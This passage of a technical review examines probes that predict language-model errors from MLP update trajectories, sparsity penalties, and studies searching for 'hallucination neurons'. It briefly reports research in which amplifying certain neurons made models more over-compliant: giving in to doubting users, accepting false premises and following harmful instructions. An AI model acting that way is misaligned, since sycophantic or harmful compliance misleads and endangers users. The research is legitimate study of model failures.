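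Seven of the eleven features depend on later layers because they use the endpoint, the average update length or the total path length. The exceptions are consecutive cosine, curvature, update-state alignment and cumulative coherence. A feature labeled "layer 5" may therefore differ between right and wrong answers because of something that happens in layer 25. This matters for anyone using the features to find where an error forms.

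High values of direction to final also need a baseline, because each running state is part of the sum that makes up the endpoint. If 32 updates have equal length and are all at right angles to one another, no layer builds on any other, yet the cosine between the running state at layer l and the endpoint is √(l/32), which is 0.5 at layer 8 and 0.71 at layer 16. Early commitment should mean more alignment than this baseline.

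*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) examines the same effect in the full residual stream of sixteen language models. Its measure, effective depth, summarizes how quickly the similarity between states declines as the layers get further apart. It would stay below 2 for any number of layers, even if all updates were at right angles to each other. Fifteen of the sixteen models scored lower still, which Gahtan and colleagues attribute largely to correlations between updates. High cosine similarity between layers is therefore poor evidence on its own that a model has settled on an answer, though a probe can still learn from differences between right and wrong answers at the same layer.

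Negative cosines also need a baseline. Csordás and colleagues measure the cosine between each layer's output and the full residual stream. They interpret a negative cosine as the layer erasing a feature, a cosine near zero as writing a new one, and a positive cosine as strengthening an existing one. On ten grade-school math problems, the cosines in Llama 3.1 70B were briefly positive near the start, then negative in most layers of the first half, and switched abruptly to positive around the middle. Negative cosines in the early layers therefore seem to be normal, at least in this model.

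Csordás and colleagues also warn that the cosine misses new features if an update writes them while erasing old ones. The update (−1, 1) does both, but its cosine of −0.71 with the running state reflects only the erasure. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) interprets the cosine the same way and computes it separately for attention blocks, MLP blocks and their sum, but it compares each output with the state after the addition. The same update would then have a cosine of 0, because it is at a right angle to the new state (1, 1), and would count as writing a new feature instead of erasing an old one.

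Definitions of curvature vary too. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (Pandey, Singh and Mahdid, 2026) measures the angle between successive steps of the full hidden states, which are usually averaged over the prompt's tokens. In three small models, this angle averaged 0.71 to 0.83 radians (41 to 48 degrees) for prompts that required reasoning or analogy, and 0.27 to 0.31 radians for simple variations in wording. If the curvature of MLP updates behaves similarly, an error probe could use it to recognize a type of question that the model often gets wrong, without detecting anything specific to the error.

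### Overlaps among the eleven

The eleven features carry much less information than eleven independent features would. "Signed final support" always equals "update to final" because its formula is the same cosine written out. Eusebi and colleagues acknowledge this and list both because the two describe the quantity in different geometric terms. Signed final support also ignores the update's length, although they present it as taking magnitude into account. Its formula divides by that length, so a tiny update and a huge one in the same direction get the same score. The same is true of "contradictory support".

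Curvature is 1 minus the consecutive cosine, so a linear probe gains nothing from having both. A weight of 2 on curvature has the same effect as a weight of −2 on the cosine and a change in the constant. Cumulative path fraction is also redundant for a linear probe, because it is the sum of the relative update magnitudes so far, divided by the number of layers. In the example, its value at layer 2 is (0.94 + 0.66)/3 ≈ 0.53. This feature can still be convenient because the probe can use it to capture a pattern over many layers with a single weight, which matters when a penalty discourages using many weights.

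Contradictory support and orthogonal mass fraction are functions of the update's cosine with the endpoint as well, but they are not linear functions. With c for the cosine and a₁, a₂ and a₃ for the weights, the three features together contribute

a₁c + a₂ max(0, −c) + a₃ √(1 − c²)

to the probe's sum. The first two terms let the probe treat support and opposition differently. It could, for example, raise the estimated chance of error when an update opposes the endpoint and ignore how strongly other updates support it. The third term has the same value for c = 0.5 and c = −0.5 and is largest at a right angle, so it can pick out updates that do neither. The probe remains linear in its inputs, but it can respond to the cosine in a non-linear way. The price is that the weight on any one of these features means little without the other two.

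### Why only feed-forward updates?

Eusebi and colleagues leave attention out because earlier research identifies MLP blocks as important for storing and recalling facts. One of the three papers they cite, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), describes an MLP block as a memory in which each neuron has a key and a value. The key determines how strongly the neuron responds to the input, and the block sums the values, weighted by these responses. The paper conjectures that keys capture patterns in the text and that values represent the words likely to follow them.

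*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) gives more direct evidence, but for a different token. Meng and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They added noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", which made the model likely to get the answer wrong. Then they restored parts of the original computation to see which ones brought the right answer back. At the last token of the subject, restoring MLP contributions raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention. At the last token of the prompt, where Eusebi and colleagues take their measurements, attention mattered more. Meng and colleagues suggest that the MLP blocks recall facts at the subject and that attention in later layers copies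 the result to the end.

The third paper, *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* by Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), traces factual errors in three models. For each error, Yu and colleagues checked whether the MLP output at the subject's last token ever ranked the true answer among the top 1 percent of the vocabulary. If it never did, they concluded that the model had failed to retrieve the knowledge. If it did, they attributed the error to later attention blocks failing to select the right answer from the retrieved knowledge. Selection failures made up 77.9 percent of the errors in Llama 2, 69.8 percent in Pythia and 32.7 percent in GPT-J. Retrieval failures involve MLP blocks at an earlier token and selection failures involve attention, so neither kind originates in the updates that Eusebi and colleagues record.

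Results on multiple-choice questions support the same conclusion. In Olmo 7B, Wiegreffe and colleagues found that the MLP outputs at the last token raised the logits of all four answer letters about equally. The chosen letter's lead over the others came from attention, mainly in layers 26, 27 and 29. This result again covers only correct answers. It comes from HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most sensible continuation of a text and is also one of the five datasets that Eusebi and colleagues use.

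MLP updates at the last token can still carry signs of an error, because each MLP block reads the residual stream after attention has written to it. But because update-state alignment leaves out attention, an update that contradicts the earlier MLP updates may still reinforce the residual stream. Suppose that attention adds (−3, 0) in the second layer of the example, just before the MLP block writes (−1, 1). The earlier MLP updates sum to (2, 0), so update-state alignment is −0.71. Ignoring the embedding, the residual stream at that point is (−1, 0), so the update's cosine with it is +0.71.

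Some evidence suggests that the full residual stream is more informative. In *Curved Inference*, Manson (2025) changed the emotional or moral tone of short prompts to two small models and looked for changes in curvature. These changes appeared consistently in the residual stream, but not in MLP or attention outputs alone. The evidence is indirect because the experiment tested tone rather than errors and didn't add up the MLP outputs into running states.

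Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, built an error detector that covers both attention and MLP blocks. At each layer, they measure how closely the direction of the combined attention and MLP update matches the hidden states of the tokens that attention weights most. A close match indicates that attention dominates the update, and a poor match indicates that the MLP block does. This gives one score per layer, and the layer 11 score alone reached an AUROC of 0.77 on one hallucination dataset. The balance between attention and MLP blocks therefore seems to contain information about errors, but none of the eleven features measures it. Eusebi and colleagues do not test a version of their features that includes attention, so the effect of leaving it out is unknown.

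### What the probe receives

The probe's input consists of every feature at every layer, followed by the same numbers multiplied by the MSP. With φ for the list of features, the input is

z = [φ, MSP × φ]

and the probe computes σ(w · z + b), the logistic formula from before. For a model with 32 layers, eleven features make 352 numbers, or 704 with the products. Counting the two identical features once leaves ten distinct ones, so the probe has 2 × 32 × 10 = 640 weights plus the constant b. A linear probe on all the hidden states at the same token would need 131,072 weights in a model with vectors of 4,096 entries. Training with an elastic-net penalty then sets many of the 640 to zero.

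The probe's inputs include the MSP, although it is not listed separately. Consecutive cosine at the first layer and direction to final at the last layer are always 1, so multiplying either by the MSP gives the MSP itself. The probe can therefore use this standard confidence score alone if the trajectory adds nothing.

The products allow the importance of a feature to change with the model's confidence. If a feature f has weight w and its product with the MSP has weight v, together they contribute

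wf + v × MSP × f = (w + v × MSP) f

to the sum. The expression in brackets is the effective weight of the feature. Eusebi and colleagues give the example of curvature, which they expect to be a stronger sign of error when the model is confident than when it is already unsure. Suppose that w is −0.2 and v is 1. For an answer with an MSP of 0.25, the effective weight is 0.05, so an increase of 1 in curvature raises the odds of an error by only 5 percent. For an answer with an MSP of 0.9, the effective weight is 0.7, and the same increase doubles the odds.

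In this example, w is negative even though more curvature always makes an error more likely. This is because w alone is the effective weight at an MSP of 0, which cannot occur, since the most probable of four options has a probability of at least 0.25. A chart of the weights on φ alone can therefore show the wrong sign for every answer the model could give. Finding the correct sign also requires the weights on the products.

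## How a sparsity penalty selects features, and the test case of hallucination neurons

Eusebi and colleagues interpret the weights that survive their probe's elastic-net penalty as showing where errors form. This assumes that the surviving features matter more than the discarded ones, but a penalty can also discard a feature because another carries the same information.

### How a penalty produces exact zeros

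Without a penalty, training looks for the weights with the smallest total loss. With a penalty, it minimizes

C × (total loss) + R(w)

where R(w) grows with the size of the weights and C sets the balance between the two parts. A small C means a strong penalty. scikit-learn's *Linear Models*, a guide to the software library that Eusebi and colleagues use, gives three main choices for R:

- L1, also known as the lasso: |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|
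- L2, also known as ridge: ½(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)
- Elastic net: ρ × L1 + (1 − ρ) × L2, with ρ between 0 and 1

Only a penalty with an L1 part produces exact zeros. To see why, take a probe with a single feature, and suppose that C times its loss is ½(w − a)². The best weight without a penalty is then a. Adding a penalty moves it as follows:

| Best weight without a penalty | With L1 | With L2 |
|---|---|---|
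| 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.005 |

L2 halves every weight, so a small weight shrinks but never reaches zero. L1 subtracts 1 from every weight, stopping at zero. In the second row, raising the weight from 0 to 0.01 would lower the loss by about 0.006. Under L1, this would add 0.01 to the penalty, more than the reduction in loss, so the weight stays at zero. Under L2, it would add only 0.00005, so the weight moves away from zero.

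The same logic gives a rule for logistic regression with an L1 penalty. A feature's weight stays at zero as long as the sum of (p − y)x over all training answers lies between −1/C and 1/C, where x is the feature's value for an answer, p is the probe's estimated chance of error, and y is the error label. While the weight is zero, p − y is the gap between the prediction from the other features and the label, so a feature gets a nonzero weight only if it helps to reduce the remaining gaps. If the probe already uses a near-copy of the feature, the feature can do little to reduce them, and its weight may stay at zero even if it predicts errors well on its own.

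The L1 penalty also depends on each feature's units. If a researcher expresses a feature in units half as large, its values double, so the weight it needs and the penalty on that weight both halve. Researchers therefore often rescale all features to the same spread before training.

Zou, one of the two statisticians who proposed the elastic net, explains the zeros geometrically in a talk on the method. For two weights, the points with |w₁| + |w₂| ≤ 1 form a diamond with its corners on the axes. The best point in the diamond is often a corner, where one of the weights is zero. The corresponding region for L2 is a circle, which has no corners. The elastic net's region keeps the diamond's corners, so it also produces zeros, but its sides are curved, which affects how it treats correlated features.

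### Fixing the number of neurons in advance

A researcher can also limit the number of features directly. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained k-sparse probes, which are linear classifiers with at most k non-zero weights. The probes took as input the activations of individual neurons in the feed-forward blocks of seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers tested more than 100 properties of the input text, such as whether it was in French or whether a token was a verb.

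Finding the best set of k neurons is hard because there are often too many sets to try them all. For example, there are more than 10¹⁹ ways to choose eight neurons from 1,024. The simplest shortcut is to rank neurons by how much their average activation differs between texts with and without the property, and keep the top k. Another is to train a probe on all the neurons with an L1 penalty and keep the k neurons with the largest weights. Gurnee and colleagues also used an optimization method that can prove it has found the best set, but only for small k, and it often could not do so within their one-minute limit.

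They scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that the probe flags, and runs from 0 to 1. Averaged over models and properties, and using the best layer each time, the results were:

| How the neurons were chosen | One neuron | Eight neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in average activation | 0.832 | 0.890 |
| Largest weights under L1 | 0.818 | 0.906 |
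| Provably optimal search, where it finished | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| At random | 0.573 | 0.755 |

The three deliberate methods perform almost equally well. Eight random neurons do much better than one, which suggests that information about many properties is spread widely. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a search for the smallest sufficient set can miss important neurons that are redundant in the data. They propose removing the selected neurons and repeating the search until no good predictors remain.

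Some single neurons did look specialized. One neuron in the 70-million-parameter model responded to French text. When the researchers fixed its activation at zero, the loss on French text rose by 8 percent, while the loss on other languages barely changed. In the largest model, the same experiment on a French neuron raised the loss by only 0.2 percent.

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for a neuron that responds to falsehoods, using true and false completions of factual sentences, but did not find one. Probes that used few neurons did poorly, and accuracy kept rising until the probe used about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90 percent at the best layer. They suspect that even this probe detected unexpected words rather than falsehood. The test used prepared statements, so it does not show whether a few neurons can predict the models' own errors.

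### When two features carry the same information

The L1 penalty has no basis for choosing between two of the trajectory features, the consecutive cosine c and the curvature 1 − c. Suppose that the best probe needs to add 2c to its sum. It can do so in several ways:

| Weight on c | Weight on 1 − c | Constant | Contribution to the sum | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2c | 2 | 2 |
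| 1 | −1 | 1 | 2c | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | −2 | 2 | 2c | 2 | 2 |

All three probes make identical predictions for every answer and have the same L1 penalty. The same is true of every probe in between, such as one with weights of 1.5 and −0.5, so no amount of data can determine which one is right. But a chart of the weights would show a single positive cell for the cosine in the first probe and a single negative cell for curvature in the third.

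The solution then depends on the software. In lecture notes on high-dimensional data, Breheny points out that L1 solutions are not always unique, and that coordinate descent, a common fitting method, can return different weights if the features are in a different order. According to scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression* page, one of its solvers, liblinear, penalizes the constant as well as the weights. In the example, this would break the tie in favor of the first row, where the constant is 0, for a reason unrelated to the language model.

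Adding a ridge (L2) penalty makes the solution unique. This penalty is lowest in the middle row, so any elastic net with ρ below 1 favors an even split of the weight. Even at ρ = 0.95, the total penalty is 1.95 for the middle row and 2 for the other two. Eusebi and colleagues tried 64 settings for each model and dataset, and kept the one with the lowest AURC on the validation set. Ten of these settings were pure L1, and the other 54 were elastic nets with ρ from 0.10 to 0.95. The paper does not report which settings were selected. If an elastic net was selected, a map should show cosine and curvature at each layer with equal and opposite weights, but if pure L1 was selected, the division between the two is arbitrary.

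Here the ambiguity is easy to handle, because both features describe the same bend in the same layer, and anyone who knows the formulas can combine their weights. It is more serious when the features come from different parts of the network. Suppose a feature in layer 10 and another in layer 25 have a correlation of 0.95. The layer 10 feature may predict errors slightly better in one sample of questions, and the layer 25 feature may do so in another. An L1 probe could then switch from one to the other with almost no change in its predictions, while the apparent location of the error moves by fifteen layers.

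As Zou describes, the lasso tends to select one variable from a correlated group and drop the rest. *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) reports that an elastic net tends to keep or drop strongly correlated features together. An elastic-net map is therefore more informative about redundancy, because both layers would appear in it. But the penalty produces the even split between them, so the split doesn't mean that the language model relies on both layers equally, or that it relies on either.

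### Searching for hallucination neurons

The best-documented test of these problems comes from research on hallucination neurons. A hallucination is an answer that sounds plausible but is factually wrong. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used an L1 probe to look for individual neurons that predict hallucinations, which it calls H-neurons, and reported that fewer than one neuron in a thousand is enough to predict them.

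They first needed a number for how active each neuron is. A neuron's activation alone would be misleading, because a strongly activated neuron has little effect if its output weights are small. Gao and colleagues therefore take the vector that the neuron adds to the output of its feed-forward block, and divide its length by the length of the block's whole output:

contribution of neuron j = ‖output of neuron j‖ / ‖output of the whole block‖

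Gao and colleagues call this measure CETT. If a block had only two neurons, writing (3, 0) and (0, 4), its output would be (3, 4), with a length of 5, and the contributions would be 0.6 and 0.8. If the second neuron wrote (−3, 1) instead, the output would be (0, 1) and the contributions would be 3 and 3.16. Contributions can exceed 1 and need not add up to 1, so the ratio is not a true fraction, although they describe it as the fraction of the information flow that belongs to the neuron. The measure also ignores signs, so two neurons that write exactly opposite vectors get the same score.

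For training data, the researchers sampled ten answers to each of many questions from TriviaQA, a collection of general trivia. They kept 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly all ten times and 1,000 that it got wrong all ten times without declining to answer. GPT-4o marked the words that contained the actual answer. The researchers then averaged each neuron's contribution over these words and, separately, over the rest of the reply.

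The probe had to give a high score to the answer words of wrong replies and a low score to all other words in the replies, including the answer words of correct ones. This design should keep out neurons that respond to any factual claim or are active throughout a reply. Gao and colleagues count a neuron as an H-neuron only if its weight is positive, which means that a larger contribution from it raises the estimated chance of a hallucination.

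The filter makes the labels reliable, but it also makes the task easier by removing every question that the model gets right only sometimes. It keeps a question whether the model gives ten different wrong answers or the same wrong answer ten times. The probe may therefore have learned largely to distinguish familiar questions from unfamiliar ones, which is closer to detecting uncertainty than to detecting confident errors.

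Gao and colleagues tested the probes on single replies to trivia questions, NQ-Open (questions from web users), BioASQ (biomedical questions) and a set of questions about things that don't exist, such as the maker of an invented medicine called "volor pri octacap". The sets about real things had equal numbers of right and wrong replies. For comparison, they trained probes on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table gives the accuracy in percent, first for H-neurons and then for random neurons.

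| Model | H-neurons as share of all neurons | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.035% | 78.4 / 61.7 | 71.5 / 56.1 | 75.5 / 59.4 | 91.1 / 80.9 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.001% | 81.0 / 61.1 | 71.3 / 56.8 | 69.5 / 52.8 | 86.6 / 57.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.010% | 76.9 / 62.0 | 70.7 / 59.7 | 71.0 / 56.0 | 71.9 / 56.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.018% | 83.6 / 65.2 | 68.6 / 58.5 | 72.0 / 61.8 | 95.9 / 58.2 |
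| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002% | 70.1 / 56.1 | 63.3 / 53.0 | 66.0 / 52.9 | 43.1 / 50.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.001% | 82.7 / 68.4 | 67.2 / 58.9 | 74.3 / 66.9 | 96.7 / 69.6 |

H-neurons do better than random neurons in 23 of the 24 comparisons, often by more than ten points, and they carry over from trivia to biomedical questions. This is good evidence that very few neurons can predict errors on questions the probe has never seen. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B on invented entities, where H-neurons score 43.1 percent and random neurons score 50.6 percent. The paper nevertheless describes H-neurons as better in every model and setting.

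Beating random neurons, however, is weak evidence that H-neurons are special. An L1 probe selects the best predictors from hundreds of thousands of neurons, so these should beat a random handful. A harder test would be to remove the H-neurons, run the selection again and test the second set, as Gurnee and colleagues recommend. If the second set did nearly as well, the H-neurons would not be special. The random neurons already provide slight evidence of this, since they reach 68.4 percent on trivia in Llama-3.3-70B with only one neuron in 100,000.

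### Changing the neurons' activity

Gao and colleagues also multiplied the activation of each H-neuron by a factor between 0 and 3 while the model was running, where 0 switches the neuron off and 1 leaves it unchanged. They hypothesized that H-neurons promote over-compliance, a tendency to give users what they ask for at the expense of truth or safety. On this view, inventing an answer is one way of complying with a request the model can't properly fulfil.

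They measured four kinds of compliance: answering questions that rest on a false premise (such as one about cats' feathers), adopting false information from the prompt, giving up a correct answer when the user doubts it, and following harmful instructions. Compliance generally rose as the factor increased, and more steeply in the three smaller models than in the three larger ones. The increase was not always steady. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, giving in to a doubting user first became more common and then less common.

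These results show that the neurons affect the model's behavior, but not that they have a special role in compliance. The paper's main results compare different strengths of the same intervention and don't include a control that scales random neurons. Tripling the activity of any group of influential neurons might make a model less careful. Also, adopting false information from a prompt is not always a fault, since some tasks require the model to work with the text it receives.

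The researchers chose the penalty strength C to maximize the sum of the probe's accuracy and the model's score on TriviaQA with the selected neurons switched off. This favors neurons that the model doesn't need to answer trivia questions, so good trivia performance after suppression is partly a result of this selection method.

In a last experiment, Gao and colleagues applied the probes without retraining to the base versions of the models, from before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The probes still ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than chance, with an AUROC above 0.86 on trivia for both Mistral models. They conclude that H-neurons emerge during the initial training on text. The result shows that the predictive signal exists before the assistant training. But other neurons might carry the same signal in the base model too, so the result adds little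 evidence for singling out these particular neurons.

### Five checks on the selected neurons

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search with Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. Each model has 34 layers of 10,240 neurons, or 348,160 in total. The researchers used 2,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open, again keeping only those whose ten answers were all right or all wrong.

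| Model | Questions | Neurons selected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | TriviaQA | 9 | 0.811 |
| Gemma 3 4B | BioASQ | 8 | 0.974 |
| Gemma 3 4B | NQ-Open | 4 | 0.628 |
| MedGemma 4B | TriviaQA | 4 | 0.735 |
| MedGemma 4B | BioASQ | 7 | 0.955 |
| MedGemma 4B | NQ-Open | 2 | 0.612 |

Cavus and colleagues therefore replicate the detection result with even fewer neurons than Gao and colleagues, whose share for Gemma-3-4B amounts to about 35 neurons. Detection is impressive for biomedical questions and modest for web questions. The task may have been easier, though, because Cavus and colleagues count a refusal as a wrong answer, whereas Gao and colleagues excluded questions that the model declined to answer. A probe that recognizes refusals would score somewhat higher without detecting any hallucination.

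The paper compares different quantities when it claims to exceed the original results on trivia and biomedical questions. For trivia, it compares an AUROC 0.311 above guessing with an accuracy 14.9 points above that of random neurons. Accuracy that weights right and wrong answers equally is a better match, because the original test sets were balanced. By that measure, the accuracy for Gemma is 71.2 percent on trivia, compared with 76.9 percent in the original study. It is also lower on web questions (62.9 against 70.7 percent) and much higher only on biomedical ones (91.6 against 71.0 percent). But Cavus and colleagues trained a new probe on biomedical questions, while Gao and colleagues applied their trivia probe.

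The main contribution of the paper is a set of five checks on whether the selected neurons are the place where the signal is, or just one of many places where a probe can find it. The first three use Gemma alone, and for trivia they use a second run that selected ten neurons:

| Check | Warning sign | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons with a correlation above 0.7, positive or negative, with a neuron outside the set | More than about 30% | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
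| Overlap between selections on resampled data | Below 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Selected neurons that also rank at the top under L2 | Below 50% | 10% | 25% | 0% |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 have at least one close substitute that the probe did not select. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such high correlations, even with 348,160 neurons to compare, because the highest correlation in normally distributed noise over 500 replies would be only about 0.2. Part of the correlation may come from the CETT measure. All contributions in a layer have the same denominator, so they rise together whenever the block's whole output gets shorter. The paper does not report how common close substitutes are among neurons in general. If most neurons have them, the problem affects any L1 search among neurons, not just the search for H-neurons.

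To test how stable the selection is, Cavus and colleagues drew five new training sets by bootstrapping, which means picking examples from the original set at random and allowing repeats. They selected neurons on each set and measured the overlap between every two selections by the Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons in both divided by the number in at least one. For example, two sets of eight neurons that share five have a similarity of 5/11, or 0.45. The observed values ranged from 0.45 to 0.69, so a substantial part of the selection changes when the sample changes. The overlap is still far above chance, since two random sets of this size would almost never share a neuron. The threshold of 0.7 is harsh for small sets, because two sets of four neurons that differ in just one have a similarity of 3/5 and would fail.

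**Agreement between penalties.** The researchers retrained the probe with an L2 penalty and took as many top-ranked neurons as L1 had selected. At most a quarter of the L1 neurons were among them, and for NQ-Open none were. This is expected from the example with cosine and curvature. L1 can put all the weight on one member of a correlated group, while L2 spreads it over the whole group, so each member may rank low. The disagreement is therefore largely due to the correlations found in the first check, and the two checks should not count as independent evidence.

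**Comparison with random neurons.** For the fourth check, Cavus and colleagues switched off the selected neurons or doubled their activity, and measured how often the model answered correctly. They tested Gemma on trivia and MedGemma on biomedical questions, with 500 held-out questions and five random seeds.

| Intervention | Gemma, TriviaQA | MedGemma, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 48.6% |
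| H-neurons switched off | 47.2% | 47.7% |
| H-neurons doubled | 49.0% | 46.7% |
| Random neurons from the same layers | 48.2% | 50.4% |

Switching off H-neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points in Gemma and 0.9 points in MedGemma. The paper calls both effects statistically significant, but it tested them only against the unchanged model. It also says that random neurons do not reproduce the effects, but switching off random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 points in Gemma, more than half the effect of the H-neurons, and raised it by 1.8 points in MedGemma. On 500 questions, one point is five questions. Without a direct test of H-neurons against random neurons, the table provides little evidence that the two affect accuracy differently.

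The direction of the effect is also ambiguous. Accuracy fell without the H-neurons, though it might be expected to rise if they produce hallucinations. The model may have declined to answer more often, which counts as wrong here and would fit Gao and colleagues' theory of over-compliance. It may also have become slightly worse at everything. Cavus and colleagues did not test its general abilities after the intervention, and they call such a test the most important follow-up.

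The last check compares the neurons selected for different datasets and models. In Gemma, the trivia and biomedical sets share four neurons, the trivia and web sets share one, and the biomedical and web sets share none. Gemma's trivia set shares three neurons with MedGemma's biomedical set.

Such overlaps would be extremely unlikely if each set were drawn at random from 348,160 neurons, but probes don't select neurons at random. Some neurons may vary more than others or respond to many kinds of text, so probes for quite different properties might select them too. A better baseline would be the overlap with neurons selected for an unrelated label, similar to Hewitt and Liang's control tasks.

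Cavus and colleagues single out neuron 4146 in layer 16 as the strongest candidate for a shared mechanism, because it appears in two of the overlaps. But both overlaps involve Gemma's trivia set, so they are not independent. MedGemma is also a further-trained version of Gemma, so some overlap between the two is to be expected. The researchers did not switch off this neuron alone, and do not claim that it encodes hallucination.

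### Detection without localization

Cavus and colleagues also tested each of Gemma's three probes on the other two question sets, without retraining. The results, again as AUROC, were:

| Trained on | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on BioASQ | Tested on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.811 | 0.868 | 0.721 |
| BioASQ | 0.626 | 0.969 | 0.646 |
| NQ-Open | 0.684 | 0.809 | 0.702 |

Every probe does better than guessing on every set. The web probe ranks errors on biomedical questions quite well (0.809), even though no neuron was selected for both kinds of questions in the overlap check. The information that predicts errors must therefore be available from different neurons, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it is located in a particular few.

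The trivia probe transfers best, beating the web probe even on web questions. The biomedical probe is the best on biomedical questions and the worst on the others. When a probe still ranks answers well in a new domain, its threshold for calling an answer wrong may not work there. On biomedical questions, the web probe has an AUROC of 0.809 but a balanced accuracy of only 54 percent, so using it there would require labelled biomedical answers to set a new threshold.

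The web probe scores 0.702 on its own questions in this table but 0.628 in the earlier one because the values come from separate runs. This difference of 0.074 is far larger than the 0.016 gap between Gemma and MedGemma on the same questions, so the paper's claim that Gemma is consistently better may not hold for web questions.

Cavus and colleagues conclude that detection and localization are separate claims that need separate tests. There is good evidence that the selected neurons predict errors on new questions (detection), but the evidence does not support the claim that these particular neurons, and not others, encode the behavior (localization). They suggest that the L1 probe selects a few neurons from a larger correlated group that jointly carries the signal. Their results fit this explanation well, though they did not map the larger group.

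Cavus and colleagues describe the thresholds for their five checks as empirical guidelines. They did not try the checks on a behavior whose location is already known, so it is unclear whether a truly localized function would pass. A network may have several neurons that do the same job, and each would then have a highly correlated partner even though the function is located in all of them. The two models they tested also belong to the same family. Still, a selection of neurons that fails these checks needs other evidence before anyone treats it as a location, and intervening on those neurons does not provide that evidence if it works no better than intervening on random ones.

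Most of the checks would also work on the trajectory probe of Eusebi and colleagues, which has the advantage of fitting fewer weights to more examples. For a model with 32 layers, they fit 640 weights to about 8,000 answers, whereas Gao and colleagues fit 348,160 weights to 4,000 examples for Gemma-3-4B. But the trajectory features are correlated by construction. The running states after layers 20 and 21 differ by a single update, so their cosines with the endpoint will usually be very similar. With little or no ridge in the penalty, the fit could put the weight on either layer, and with more ridge it would spread the weight over both. Eusebi and colleagues use one fixed random seed for all splits and fits and do not report which features are selected on resampled data, so it is unknown how far the strongest weights on their maps would move with a different sample of questions.

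## How well compact probes predict errors

A probe can predict errors well even if a different sample would change which features it selects. The main evidence on how well the trajectory probe predicts errors comes from 45 tests in which Eusebi and colleagues compare it with the model's own confidence and with a much larger probe.

### Nine models and five tasks

Eusebi and colleagues tested nine models whose weights anyone can download: three from Meta's Llama series, four Qwen models from Alibaba and two from DeepSeek. The smallest has 3 billion parameters and the largest 72 billion. The five datasets come from Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*, and each has 10,000 multiple-choice questions:

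- MMLU: exam questions on academic subjects
- CosmosQA: questions about everyday stories that require reading between the lines
- HellaSwag: choosing the likeliest continuation of an event
- HaluDial: choosing the right reply in a dialogue
- HaluSum: choosing the right summary of a news article

HaluDial and HaluSum originally offered only two options, one correct and one containing a hallucination. Ye and colleagues added two more, taken at random from other questions. A summary of another article should be easy to rule out, so the choice is usually still between the original two.

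Eusebi and colleagues trained a separate probe for each model and dataset. They used 6,500 questions to fit the weights and 1,500 to choose the penalty, then refitted the probe on all 8,000 and scored it on the remaining 2,000. They compared it with three alternatives. The first is the MSP. The second is a small neural network that reads the hidden states of every layer, which they call the ceiling. The third is the same sparse probe with only the trajectory features, without the MSP or its products. Averaged over the nine models, the AURC values (times 100, lower is better) are:

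| Dataset | MSP | Trajectory features alone | Compact probe | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 21.1 | 17.4 | 16.5 | 16.6 |
| CosmosQA | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| HellaSwag | 13.0 | 12.0 | 10.9 | 10.5 |
| HaluDial | 23.3 | 17.7 | 17.1 | 14.4 |
| HaluSum | 34.2 | 17.6 | 17.4 | 10.8 |

The compact probe beats the MSP in 41 of the 45 cases. The biggest gain is for Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU, where AURC falls from 50.5 to 28.7. The four losses are 0.2 points or less, but nine of the wins are also smaller than one point. These results come from a single split of the data, and differences that small could reverse on another split. HaluSum accounts for 56 percent of the total improvement, and HaluDial for another 21 percent.

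The trajectory features alone beat the MSP in 35 cases. Adding the MSP helps most on HellaSwag and hardly at all on HaluSum. On CosmosQA, where the models make few errors and the MSP already ranks them well, the trajectory features alone are worse than the MSP on average.

### What it means to beat a failing baseline

The probe gains most where the MSP does worst, with a rank correlation of 0.78 across the 45 cases. Part of this correlation is automatic, because the gain is the MSP's AURC minus the probe's. A higher MSP AURC therefore raises the gain directly, and where the MSP's AURC is 2, the probe can gain at most two points. Eusebi and colleagues describe the gains as scaling with the MSP's miscalibration, but AURC measures ranking, not calibration.

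In some cases, the MSP is hardly better than a random ranking. A random ranking has an AURC equal to the error rate, which the results table doesn't give, but it is possible to work out an upper limit. If a model gets a share r of the questions wrong, even a perfect ranking has an AURC of about

r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r)

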